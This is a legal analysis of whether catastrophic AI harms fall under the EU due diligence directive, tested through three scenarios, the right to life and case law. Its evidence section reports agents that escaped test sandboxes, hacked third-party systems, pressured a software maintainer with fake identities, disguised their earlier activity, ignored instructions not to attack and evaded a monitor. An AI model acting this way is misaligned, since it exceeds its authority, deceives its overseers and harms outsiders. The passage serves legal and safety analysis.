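# Catastrophic AI harm and the list of adverse impacts in the EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive

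## What the directive requires and what counts as an adverse impact

The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) is a European Union law that requires very large companies to identify and address the harm their business does to people and the environment. The EU adopted it on 13 June 2024 as Directive (EU) 2024/1760 and amended it in 2025 and 2026. Like any directive, it binds the member states, which must turn its rules into national law that national authorities then enforce on companies.

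The directive calls the harms it covers "adverse impacts" and defines them through an annex of human rights and environmental treaties. Much of the annex deals with matters such as child labour, forced labour, mercury and hazardous waste, and it has no entry on artificial intelligence. Yet some of the worst harms that people fear from AI would be to human life on a very large scale. Somebody might use an AI system to help kill thousands of people (mass-casualty misuse), or AI systems might act outside human direction in ways that people cannot readily correct or stop (loss of control). Whether the directive requires a company to look for such harms depends first on whether they fit the definition of adverse impacts.

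### Due diligence and its gateway

Due diligence under the directive is a continuing process. Article 5 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) sets out the steps, and the 2026 amendment left that article unchanged. A company must build due diligence into its policies and risk management. It must identify actual and potential adverse impacts, prevent or mitigate the potential ones, end the actual ones and provide a remedy for those it has caused. It must also consult the people affected, run a complaints procedure, monitor its own measures and report publicly.

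The duty is one of effort. Companies must take "appropriate measures", meaning measures that match the severity and likelihood of the impact and that the company can reasonably take. A company that has done all this and still misses an impact faces no penalty for it under the directive. That last point comes from recital 40 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law known as Omnibus I. (Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law.)

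Each working step in the directive deals with adverse impacts. Companies identify them under Article 8, prevent them under Article 10, end them under Article 11 and remedy them under Article 12, and they must accept complaints about them under Article 14. A harm outside the definition of an adverse impact therefore triggers no duty under this directive, however many people it kills. Article 3(1)(l) defines a "severe adverse impact" as an adverse impact that is especially significant, for example because it kills people or is irreversible. A company can therefore use scale and irreversibility to rank harms that already fit the definition, but not to bring a new kind of harm into it.

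Other laws may still require the company to act. Omnibus I added Article 1(4) to clarify that the directive does not affect other Union or national law, and recital 36 gives workplace safety and product safety rules as examples.

### The definition in Article 3

Article 3(1)(d) of the current consolidated text, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), defines an adverse impact as either an adverse environmental impact or an adverse human rights impact. Points (b) and (c) of the same paragraph define those two terms.

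Point (c) defines an adverse human rights impact as an impact on persons that results from an abuse of a human right. A right can fall under this definition in two ways.

- Under point (c)(i), it is one of the 16 numbered rights and prohibitions in Part I, Section 1 of the annex (the listed rights).
- Under point (c)(ii), the residual clause, it is missing from those 16 but contained in one of the treaties in Part I, Section 2 (the listed instruments), and it meets three further conditions, on whether a company can abuse the right, how directly the abuse injures a protected interest, and whether the company could have foreseen the risk.

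Point (b) defines an adverse environmental impact as an adverse impact on the environment that results from breaching the prohibitions and obligations in points 15 and 16 of the listed rights or in Part II of the annex. Points 15 and 16 therefore count under both the human rights and environmental headings. A human right outside the 16 listed may still be covered through its treaty, but point (b) has no equivalent residual clause. It excludes any environmental obligation missing from the annex, even if the annex includes other obligations from the same treaty.

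Both points require a legal wrong, an "abuse" or a "breach", as well as harm. This makes the definition harder to apply, because the treaties the annex draws on mostly impose duties on states. A lawyer has to work out what it means for a company to abuse a right that a treaty obliges governments to protect.

### The listed rights and instruments

Section 1 ties every listed right to particular treaty articles, and courts and authorities must interpret the right in line with those articles. In the table, ICCPR stands for the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, ICESCR for the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, CRC for the Convention on the Rights of the Child and ILO for the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency.

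| Point | Right or prohibition | Treaty basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right to life | ICCPR 6(1) |
| 2 | No torture or cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment | ICCPR 7 |
| 3 | Liberty and security | ICCPR 9(1) |
| 4 | No arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, family, home or correspondence, and no unlawful attacks on honour or reputation | ICCPR 17 |
| 5 | Freedom of thought, conscience and religion | ICCPR 18 |
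| 6 | Just and favourable conditions of work, including a living wage and safe workplaces | ICESCR 7, 11 |
| 7 | Workers' access to adequate food, clothing, water and sanitation at work, and to adequate housing where the company provides it | ICESCR 11 |
| 8 | Children's health, education and standard of living, and their protection from exploitation and abduction | CRC 24, 27, 28, 32, 34, 35 |
| 9 | Minimum age for employment | ILO Convention 138 |
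| 10 | No worst forms of child labour | ILO Convention 182 |
| 11 | No forced labour | ILO Convention 29 |
| 12 | No slavery, slave trade or human trafficking | ICCPR 8 |
| 13 | Freedom of association and assembly, and collective bargaining | ICCPR 21, 22; ICESCR 8; ILO Conventions 87, 98 |
| 14 | No unjustified unequal treatment in employment | ICESCR 7; ILO Conventions 100, 111 |
| 15 | No measurable environmental degradation that damages food production, water, sanitation, health, safety, property or ecosystem services | ICCPR 6(1); ICESCR 11, 12 |
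| 16 | Rights to land, resources and means of subsistence | ICCPR 1, 27; ICESCR 1, 2, 11 |

Half of the entries (points 6, 7 and 9 to 14) are mainly about work. The list protects health only for certain people or in certain settings. Point 8 protects children's health, point 6 covers conditions at work, and point 15 covers people harmed by environmental degradation. No listed right protects adults' health in general. Article 12 of the ICESCR does, but if the harm does not come through the workplace or the environment, that article could count only through the residual clause. Points 1 and 3, on life and on liberty and security, fit a harm that kills people indiscriminately more naturally, because they do not limit who the victim is or how the harm reaches them.

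Section 2 lists the two UN Covenants, the Convention on the Rights of the Child, eight ILO conventions, and a 2014 ILO protocol on forced labour. The ILO conventions include Convention 105 on the abolition of forced labour, which is not in the table. These instruments give the 16 listed rights their legal content, and the residual clause can cover only rights found in them.

### The environmental list

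Part II of the annex also has 16 items, nearly all of them narrow. Three concern mercury, two concern persistent organic pollutants and their waste, and three concern shipments of hazardous waste. Others cover trade in endangered species, trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides, ozone-depleting substances, natural heritage sites, wetlands, pollution from ships and dumping at sea. The first item is the broadest, an obligation to avoid or minimise adverse impacts on biological diversity. It also covers two protocols to the Convention on Biological Diversity, one on living modified organisms and one on genetic resources.

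*Corporate Environmental and Climate Due Diligence and Reporting in the EU* (Van den Berghe, Riccardi and colleagues, 2026), a legal analysis from the campaigning organisations ClientEarth and Frank Bold, describes the directive's approach to environmental damage as twofold. Points 15 and 16 of the listed rights cover environmental damage that has consequences for people. Part II covers environmental damage even if it hurts no one, but only where a company has breached one of the specified obligations. Van den Berghe, Riccardi and colleagues criticise this complexity because companies may interpret the same duty differently and leave serious damage unaddressed. A company would face the same uncertainty if it tried to fit an unusual harm, such as one caused by AI, into either category.

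### What the annex leaves out

The annex omits much that a lawyer might expect to find there, including the EU's own Charter of Fundamental Rights, the European Convention on Human Rights and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Legal interests protected by the CS3D* (2024) lists further omissions: the UN conventions on discrimination against women and on migrant workers, the UN declarations on indigenous peoples and on human rights defenders, and international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. The annex also leaves out all treaties on climate, weapons and AI, including the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

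The annex can cover a right even when it omits an instrument that protects it. The Charter and the European Convention both protect life, but so does Article 6 of the ICCPR, which the annex includes. Omitting an instrument matters when that instrument protects something the listed ones do not, or imposes a more exact duty than they do, and an AI treaty could do either.

Cuatrecasas argues that companies should look beyond the literal wording of the lists. It relies on recitals 32 to 37 of the 2024 directive, which present the law as aiming to cover human rights comprehensively and allow for further standards, for instance on indigenous peoples or persons with disabilities, depending on the circumstances. The argument gives some support to a broad reading of an existing entry, but it cannot add a new one, because recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but do not override its articles,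 and Article 3 refers to the annex. Omnibus I has also made the argument slightly harder to make. According to its recital 36, the directive does not aim at "a comprehensive framework for the protection of human rights or the environment". The recital is meant to separate general due diligence from specialised law such as product safety, not to shorten the list of rights, but a company resisting a broad reading would certainly cite it.

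### Whose operations count

A harm can be an adverse impact and still lie outside a company's duty, because Article 8 also requires a link to particular operations. Companies must look for adverse impacts that arise from their own operations, those of their subsidiaries, and those of business partners in their "chain of activities". Upstream, the chain includes suppliers' design, extraction, manufacture and transport, and the development of the product or service. Downstream, it covers only the distribution, transport and storage of a product, and only where a business partner does this for the company or on its behalf. It excludes export-controlled goods once a state has authorised their export. It also leaves out customers' use of the product and, as Van den Berghe and colleagues find, sale and disposal. If a customer uses an AI model to help kill people, the customer's act is therefore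 outside the developer's chain of activities. The deaths come within the developer's duty only if they also arise from its own operations, for instance from the way it trained, tested and released the model. The directive does not define "own operations", but Article 10(2)(d) lists changes to a company's own "design and distribution practices" among the measures of prevention, which supports the view that own operations include design and release decisions.

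### The law after Omnibus I

Omnibus I entered into force on 18 March 2026. It made the directive apply to fewer companies, at a later date and with weaker sanctions.

| | Before Omnibus I | After Omnibus I |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and more than EUR 450 million worldwide turnover | More than 5,000 employees and more than EUR 1.5 billion worldwide turnover |
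| Non-EU companies covered | More than EUR 450 million turnover in the EU | More than EUR 1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
| Deadline for national laws | 26 July 2027 | 26 July 2028 |
| Duties apply | In stages from 26 July 2028 | From 26 July 2029 for all companies |
| Maximum fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Civil liability | EU-wide rule in Article 29(1) | No EU-wide rule |
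| Climate transition plan | Compulsory | No longer required |
| Regular reassessment of measures | At least every 12 months | At least every 5 years |

A parent company is also covered if its group reaches the thresholds, and lower turnover thresholds apply to large franchising and licensing businesses. A company must meet the conditions for two financial years in a row. Van den Berghe and colleagues put the number of companies covered at 2,907. The employee threshold applies only to EU companies, which matters for AI because a developer can earn a great deal with few staff. An American developer can be covered on the basis of its EU turnover alone, while a European one with the same revenue and 4,000 employees is not covered unless it belongs to a larger group that qualifies.

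No company owes these duties yet. The European Commission must issue its main guidelines by 26 July 2027. It gives 26 July 2029 as the date from which member states apply their national measures, and public reporting follows for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2030. The five-year interval for reassessment seems long given the pace of AI development, but a company must also reassess without undue delay after a significant change, and whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe new risks have arisen.

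Omnibus I did not change what counts as an adverse impact. Its Article 4 contains all of its changes to the directive, in 22 points. Only the third point concerns the directive's definitions in Article 3(1), and it replaces two of them, "stakeholders" in point (n) and "risk factors" in point (u). No point amends Article 3(1)(b), (c) or (d), or the annex. The editors' marks in the European Union's consolidated text also show points (b) and (c) in their original 2024 wording, but that text is only a documentation tool without legal effect, so the amending directive is the better proof.

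The new definition of stakeholders narrows the group that a company must consult. The old definition included consumers, civil society organisations and anyone whose rights or interests the company's products could affect. The new one covers workers and their representatives, and individuals or communities whom the company's products, services or operations affect or could affect "directly". A company may struggle to identify those people when a danger is spread thinly across a whole population. The change does not affect the list of harms.

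### Enforcement

Each member state designates at least one supervisory authority. An EU company answers to the authority of the country where it has its registered office. A non-EU company answers to that of the country where it has a branch or, if it has none or several, where it earns most of its EU turnover. The authority can demand information and investigate on its own initiative or after any person or organisation submits a "substantiated concern". It can order a company to stop an infringement, impose a fine, and take interim measures where there is an imminent risk of severe and irreparable harm. Interim measures serve to enforce the directive's duties, and a company that ignores a harm outside the directive's definition of adverse impact has not infringed those duties, even if the harm would be catastrophic.

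The European Commission says the 3% ceiling is for the most serious violations. For a company with a worldwide turnover of EUR 1.5 billion, the ceiling is EUR 45 million.

Compensation for victims now depends on national law. The old Article 29(1) made a company liable for damage if it intentionally or negligently failed in its duties to prevent or end adverse impacts, provided that the right, prohibition or obligation in the annex was meant to protect the person harmed. Omnibus I deleted that rule, so EU law no longer obliges member states to provide for civil liability. The directive still guarantees full compensation where national law holds a company liable for a failure of due diligence. Rühl (2026) argues in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King* that member states should provide for civil liability anyway. The amended Article 4 does not prevent this, because it lists the provisions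 from which national law may not diverge, and Article 29 is not on the list.

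## Three AI harms to test against the list

To test an AI harm against the directive's definition of an adverse impact, a lawyer needs to know who suffers the harm, whose act causes it and through what steps, in whose operations those steps take place, and whether the company could have foreseen it. The phrase "AI catastrophe" is too vague to establish these facts, so this section uses three scenarios in which they differ. In each, the developer is large enough for the directive to apply.

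### Scenario A: a customer uses a model to cause an outbreak

A customer uses a company's general-purpose AI model to help cause a disease outbreak that kills thousands of people. Nearly all of the victims are strangers to both the customer and the company, and nobody could have named them beforehand.

The customer carries out the attack after the company has trained and tested the model, chosen its safeguards and released it. For anyone to die, the customer must get useful answers from the model, use them to make a working weapon and release that weapon, and the disease must spread. The company can therefore argue that a criminal's free decision came between its conduct and the deaths, and that the customer might have succeeded without the model.

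Customers' use of the model is outside the chain of activities, so only the company's own operations count here. How much happens in those operations depends on how the company supplies the model. If it runs the model itself and sells access, its own computers produce the harmful answers, and it can monitor the customer's account and close it. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download, the release is the last thing it does, and it cannot take the model back.

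### Scenario B: an agent inside the developer's systems disables hospitals

An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, is working inside its developer's own systems. Against its instructions, it breaks into hospital networks and disables them. Patients die because staff cannot treat them in time.

The victims are a more definite group than in Scenario A, although the company has no dealings with them. No human intends the attack or carries it out. An AI agent is not a legal person, so any legal wrong must lie in what people did or failed to do. The company's staff gave the agent its task and internet access, and decided how closely to monitor it.

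All of this happens in the company's own operations, with no customer or supplier involved, so Scenario B avoids the main obstacle in Scenario A. The harder issue is whether a company that intended no harm abuses anyone's rights when it fails to restrain an agent.

### Scenario C: AI systems gain a hold that people cannot reverse

AI systems come to run infrastructure and shape public decisions, and people can no longer correct or replace the systems. Nobody dies at first, but in the extreme case humans go extinct.

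Early in the scenario, the victims are whole populations who lose their say over decisions that affect them, though nobody can point to an injury. In the extreme case, the victims are everyone alive.

Responsibility is also harder to trace, because many companies may build the systems and thousands of businesses and public authorities may install them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated, distinguishes two routes to such an outcome: active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, and passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their control weakens. The active route could begin in a developer's own operations, as in Scenario B but on a far larger scale. The passive route runs mostly through customers and governments, outside the chain of activities, and each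 developer contributes only a small part of it.

### Are these harms foreseeable?

Foreseeability matters because a company must identify potential as well as actual impacts, and because the residual clause makes it a legal condition. The EU has already named the main dangers in its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to providers of models "with systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists public health, public security and fundamental rights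 among the interests at stake.

Scenario A belongs under the first of the four risks, and Scenarios B and C belong under loss of control. A developer that has signed the code has promised to look for these dangers, so it would struggle to argue later that nobody could have thought of them. The code does not establish how likely these dangers are.

#### Evidence on Scenario A

Researchers have better evidence of models' technical knowledge than of its practical effects. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since surpassed, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. They also report that in 2025 several major developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. This is probably the most useful fact about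 Scenario A for a lawyer, because it shows that developers had considered the harm before release and acted to reduce it.

Studies of whether AI helps people acquire biological weapons have mixed results. They compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. The earlier studies found little or no effect, while a more recent one found substantial help on proxy tasks, which stand in for the steps of acquiring a weapon. Bengio and colleagues caution that the earlier studies were small, may have used unrepresentative participants and soon went out of date. Researchers also cannot easily test the actual steps without risking a breach of weapons treaties or national security law. Some experts think most novices would still fail because equipment and regulated materials are hard to get and the procedures are hard to carry out. None of this research shows that an AI model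 has ever helped to cause an outbreak.

#### Evidence on Scenario B

Scenario B seems less speculative now than it would have at the beginning of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment, gained unauthorised internet access and hacked into another company's systems. According to *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank CNAS, no human directed the intrusion, and the models did it to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

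A week later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, discovered an incident in its own testing. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of them an agent went beyond the task and targeted real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It adds that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

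Developers have published their own accounts of such incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe, which suggests such conduct was rare at the time.

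In October, AISI published a study of the causes, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replayed the incident with simulated tools, so that the model could not reach the real internet. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, although it usually answered, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

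The researchers then built 100 simulated scenarios to measure how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 in none. The last two figures are hard to interpret because GPT-6 Astra usually wrote in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated, and the newer Anthropic models often suspected an alignment test, which may be why they behaved better.

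Unlike in Scenario B, nobody died in these incidents and no hospital lost its systems. The incidents also all took place in cybersecurity exercises, where the model's task was to break into something, and AISI and Anthropic had both run the models without the usual cyber safeguards. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI says that it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence on tasks outside cybersecurity.

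Even so, AISI warns that harm may arise when capable agents exceed their authority in "an internal research or privileged-access setting", which is where Scenario B begins. A developer that gives an agent internet access today can reasonably foresee that the agent might attack a stranger's computers, but it is less clear that the developer can foresee hospital deaths.

#### Evidence on Scenario C

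Scenario C has the weakest evidence. Bengio and colleagues focus on losses of control that are extremely costly or impossible to reverse, and they name three conditions: the systems must be capable enough to undermine control, they must tend to use those capabilities harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. Some experts find even human extinction plausible. Others reply that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The review concluded in February 2026 that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, and that there was too little evidence to tell whether their capabilities and tendencies would develop into one.

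The later July incidents bear on the second condition because they show agents acting harmfully outside a laboratory simulation. They also weaken the argument from monitoring. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in an earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. But a few days of misconduct against a software project is very far from lasting control of a country's infrastructure. The incidents also have no bearing on the passive route, in which no system needs to misbehave.

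### How statutes define catastrophic AI harm

Two American states have written a definition of catastrophic AI risk into law. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, applies to developers of the most advanced models, which it calls frontier models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of such a model will materially contribute to one of two results:

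- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in property damage

The harm must also come from a single incident. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, lists what the model must have done: helped create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's control. The definition excludes risks from publicly accessible information, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

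New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In March 2026 the governor signed an amended version, which closely follows the Californian law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* confirms that both laws define catastrophic risk the same way, so their thresholds are also the same.

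New York also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", some of which qualify regardless of the number of victims. These include any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a guide from an insurance publisher. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that developers have 72 hours to disclose an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months.

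Scenario A fits the shared definition well. The developer could still argue that the customer found the same information elsewhere, or that the model's help was not material. It could not avoid the definition by arguing that it had abused nobody's rights, because the definition depends on contribution to harm and, unlike the directive, does not require a legal wrong. Scenario B fits if more than 50 patients die or suffer serious injury in one incident. If ten die, the incident is below the threshold, but in New York the developer would still have to report a loss of control that caused deaths.

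Scenario C fits badly, even though the definition covers models that evade control. Its early stage involves no deaths and perhaps no property damage. If AI systems gain control over many years, it is also difficult to identify a single incident from which the harm arises, even if the process ends in extinction.

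## Testing the harms against the right to life

The right to life, point 1 of the listed rights, is the strongest candidate for covering all three scenarios. The main doubt is that, under the directive, a death counts only if it results from an "abuse" of the right, and lawyers can read "abuse" narrowly or broadly.

### The wording of entry 1

The entry ties the interpretation of the right to life to Article 6(1) of the ICCPR, which gives every human being a right to life, requires the law to protect it, and forbids arbitrary deprivation of life. As an example of abuse, the entry describes security guards who protect a company's property or staff and kill someone "due to a lack of instruction or control by the company". The words "includes, but is not restricted to" introduce this example, so other conduct can also be an abuse.

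The company in the example is at fault for failing to instruct or control the guards, though it neither kills anyone nor intends a death. A single death is enough for the example to apply. The guards need not be the company's employees, since the example covers "private or public" guards, and the public ones are presumably police officers or soldiers who answer to the state. Entry 2, on torture, uses almost the same example, so the legislators seem to have chosen this form of abuse deliberately.

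An AI agent, unlike a guard, is not a person, but this probably strengthens the case for covering it. A guard makes his own decisions and can go to prison for them, yet the company still abuses the right to life if it failed to control him. An agent has no legal responsibility, and the company that runs it can limit its permissions, record its actions and switch it off. It would be odd if the directive covered a company's failure to control a person but not its failure to control software.

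A better reply for the company is that guards may have to use force, so anyone who hires them knows that they might kill. A company that sets an agent to write code has no such warning. But this reply depends on what the company could foresee, so it gets weaker with every incident in which an agent attacks a stranger's computers.

### How the UN Human Rights Committee reads Article 6

The best guide to Article 6 is *General comment No. 36*, which the UN Human Rights Committee adopted in 2018. The Committee's independent experts monitor how states comply with the ICCPR. Its general comments are not binding, but courts often rely on them.

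The Committee warns against reading the right to life narrowly. It defines deprivation of life as life-ending harm, caused by act or omission, that is intentional or "otherwise foreseeable and preventable", so carelessness can be enough. A state can also breach Article 6 by leaving people exposed to a threat, even if no one dies. This fits the directive, which covers potential as well as actual impacts.

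Article 6(1) forbids only arbitrary deprivation of life, but the harms considered here would easily meet that condition. According to the Committee, a killing is generally arbitrary if it has no legal basis or conflicts with national or international law. Starting an epidemic or disabling a hospital would have no legal basis.

Much of the comment concerns threats from private actors. States must take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats to life from private persons and entities, including criminals and terrorist groups, as long as these do not impose a disproportionate burden. They must supervise private hospitals, transport companies and security firms. Where they authorise private guards to use lethal force, they must strictly limit the guards' powers, monitor the guards and ensure they are adequately trained. A developer controls an AI agent by similar means.

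Two passages come closer to the scenarios. The Committee says that states should, where necessary, make plans for disasters that may threaten life, and its examples include "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services", which fairly describes Scenario B. It also says that states should not develop or use autonomous weapon systems unless it is clear that their use conforms with Article 6, and one of its concerns is who would be legally responsible. This second passage applies only to weapons, but it suggests that the Committee would not put a death outside the right to life merely because a machine made the decision.

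### Narrow and broad readings of "abuse"

All these duties bind states. The directive applies the right to companies' conduct through the word "abuse", which it does not define. Recital 32, in the text published by the Council of the EU, says only that the term should be interpreted in line with international human rights law.

There are two plausible readings:

- **Narrow:** a company abuses the right to life only if it breaches the right itself. Either the company or someone acting for it must arbitrarily take a life.
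- **Broad:** a company also abuses the right if its lack of care contributes to a death that it could have foreseen and prevented, even if somebody else does the killing.

The wording of Article 3 gives some support to the narrow reading. An adverse human rights impact must result from an abuse, so an abuse must be something more than the impact itself. The word "abuse" suggests that somebody has broken a duty, as a state does when it violates a treaty, so it may set a higher threshold than a neutral word such as "harm". There is also a practical argument for the narrow reading, because if every careless contribution to a death were an abuse, ordinary road accidents and faulty products would become human rights matters, and the directive would duplicate much of traffic and product safety law.

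The drafting history suggests otherwise. *Protecting Workers’ Rights in Global Supply Chains* (Vogt and Subasinghe, 2024) notes that the European Commission's 2022 proposal referred to "violations" of rights, while the final text refers to "abuse". In international human rights law, it explains, "violation" typically means conduct attributable to a state, but "abuse" can mean conduct by anyone. Vogt and Subasinghe, who both work for labour organisations and want a strong directive, welcome the change. The Committee's usage supports their reading. It writes of "arbitrary deprivation of life by private entities" and gives private hospitals and transport companies as examples, so it evidently thinks that a company can arbitrarily deprive someone of life.

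Under the earlier General Comment No. 31, states must protect people from private acts that impair ICCPR rights only in so far as those rights are "amenable to application between private persons or entities" (quoted in International Commission of Jurists, 2015). Some rights would fail this test, such as the right to a fair trial on a criminal charge, which only a state can provide. The right to life easily passes because one private person can kill another.

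These arguments establish that a company can abuse the right to life, but not how much it must contribute to a death. The example of guards in entry 1 is the best evidence available on that question. It rules out the strictest version of the narrow reading, in which the company must intend the death or cause it by a positive act. A defender of the narrow reading can still say that guards act for the company, so a killing by them is in effect the company's own. This explanation works less well for public guards than for private ones, because the state commands public guards, so the example somewhat favours the broad reading.

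The broad reading also has milder consequences than its critics might fear, because the directive requires companies only to take appropriate measures. A supervisor could accept a fairly broad definition of abuse and still excuse a company that had taken reasonable care.

No court has yet had to apply the word to a company under the directive. The Court of Justice of the European Union would make the final decision on what the word means.

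### What the Strasbourg court has decided about risks to life

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has spent decades deciding when an authority is responsible for deaths it did not directly cause. It applies the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 2 protects life. The Convention is not a listed instrument, so the Court's judgments cannot fix the meaning of entry 1, but they are persuasive authority. The Convention binds all EU member states, and the UN Committee cites the first two cases below in the notes to its general comment. Like the comment, the cases concern the duties of states.

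#### Osman: violence by a third party

*Osman v. the United Kingdom* (European Court of Human Rights, 1998) concerned a teacher who became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. In March 1988 the teacher shot and wounded Ahmet and killed his father, Ali. The family complained that the police had missed a series of warnings.

The Court held that a state fails in its duty if the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of one or more identified individuals from a third party's crimes, and failed to take measures within their powers that might reasonably have been expected to avoid that risk. The Court rejected as too rigid the British government's argument that only gross negligence or wilful disregard should count. It also said that the duty must not place an impossible burden on the police.

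The family lost because the Court could find no decisive stage at which the police should have realised that the family might die. The police had met school staff five times in the spring of 1987, but nobody had suggested that Ahmet's life was in danger. A psychiatrist had examined the teacher three times and found no mental illness.

#### Öneryıldız: a dangerous activity

The European Court of Human Rights case *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* arose from a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul on 28 April 1993. The explosion killed 39 people, according to E-Law Resources' case summary, *Oneryildiz v Turkey*. They lived in a slum beside the tip, which was the city council's responsibility. Housing Rights Watch's *Öneryıldız v. Turquie* recounts that almost two years before the explosion, an expert report had warned the authorities that nobody had taken measures to prevent one.

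In 2004 the Court found that Turkey had violated the right to life. According to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the Court held that the duty to protect life applies to any activity, "whether public or not", that may put life at stake, and even more strongly to industrial activities that are dangerous by nature. *Oneryildiz v Turkey*, another summary of the case, reproduces a passage in which the Court adds that the public authorities responsible for such an activity are often the only ones who know enough to explain what went wrong. AI developers are often in the same position, because outsiders can rarely inspect their training methods, internal tests or records of what an agent did.

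#### Cannavacciuolo: many polluters and uncertain science

The most recent of the three cases, *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*, also goes furthest. For decades, criminal groups and businesses dumped, buried and burned waste, some of it hazardous, in a part of Campania known as the *Terra dei Fuochi* (Land of Fires). About three million people live there. On 30 January 2025 the Court unanimously found that Italy had violated the right to life by failing to protect the residents, according to Verfassungsblog's *A New Step in the Greening of the Right to Life* (2025).

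Italy had argued that nobody could prove that the pollution had caused any particular applicant's illness, but the European Court of Human Rights required only a "real and imminent" risk to life. "Real" means serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, and "imminent" means close in space and time. The court found it sufficient that Italian authorities had known of the dumping since at least the early 1990s, that a parliamentary inquiry had reported rising cancer rates in 1996, and that the applicants had lived for years in municipalities the state had identified as affected.

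The Court then explained that scientific uncertainty did not remove the duty, because an important part of the duty is to investigate the risk and assess how serious it is. If uncertainty were a defence, an authority could fail to investigate and then cite its own ignorance to deny that it ever had a duty. Heri (2025) singles out this "risk-based approach to causality", together with the due diligence obligations that the judgment adds to the right to life. Both bring the Court's reasoning closer to the directive, which also requires companies to investigate before anyone is hurt.

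#### How far the judgments apply to companies

A company lacks the police powers on which *Osman* rests, so it would be wrong to give it a general duty to protect the public from criminals. The reasoning in *Öneryıldız* transfers more easily to companies, because the council's responsibility came largely from running something dangerous, which a company can also do. At most, a lawyer can use the three cases to judge whether a company's omission is serious enough to be an abuse, by asking what the company knew or should have known, how real the danger was, and what it could reasonably have done.

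The requirement of an imminent risk should probably not carry over to the directive. The Court uses it to decide whether a state had to act at all. Article 3 has no such requirement, and companies must identify potential impacts well before they are imminent. How likely a death must be before a company has to act is a separate question.

### Applying both readings to the scenarios

The table gives the result for each scenario, on the assumption that the company could have foreseen the danger.

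| Scenario | Abuse on the narrow reading | Abuse on the broad reading | Arises from the company's own operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: outbreak | No, because the customer does not act for the company | Yes, if poor safeguards contributed to the deaths | Arguable |
| B: hospitals | Probably, because the agent was working for the company | Yes, if the company controlled the agent carelessly | Yes |
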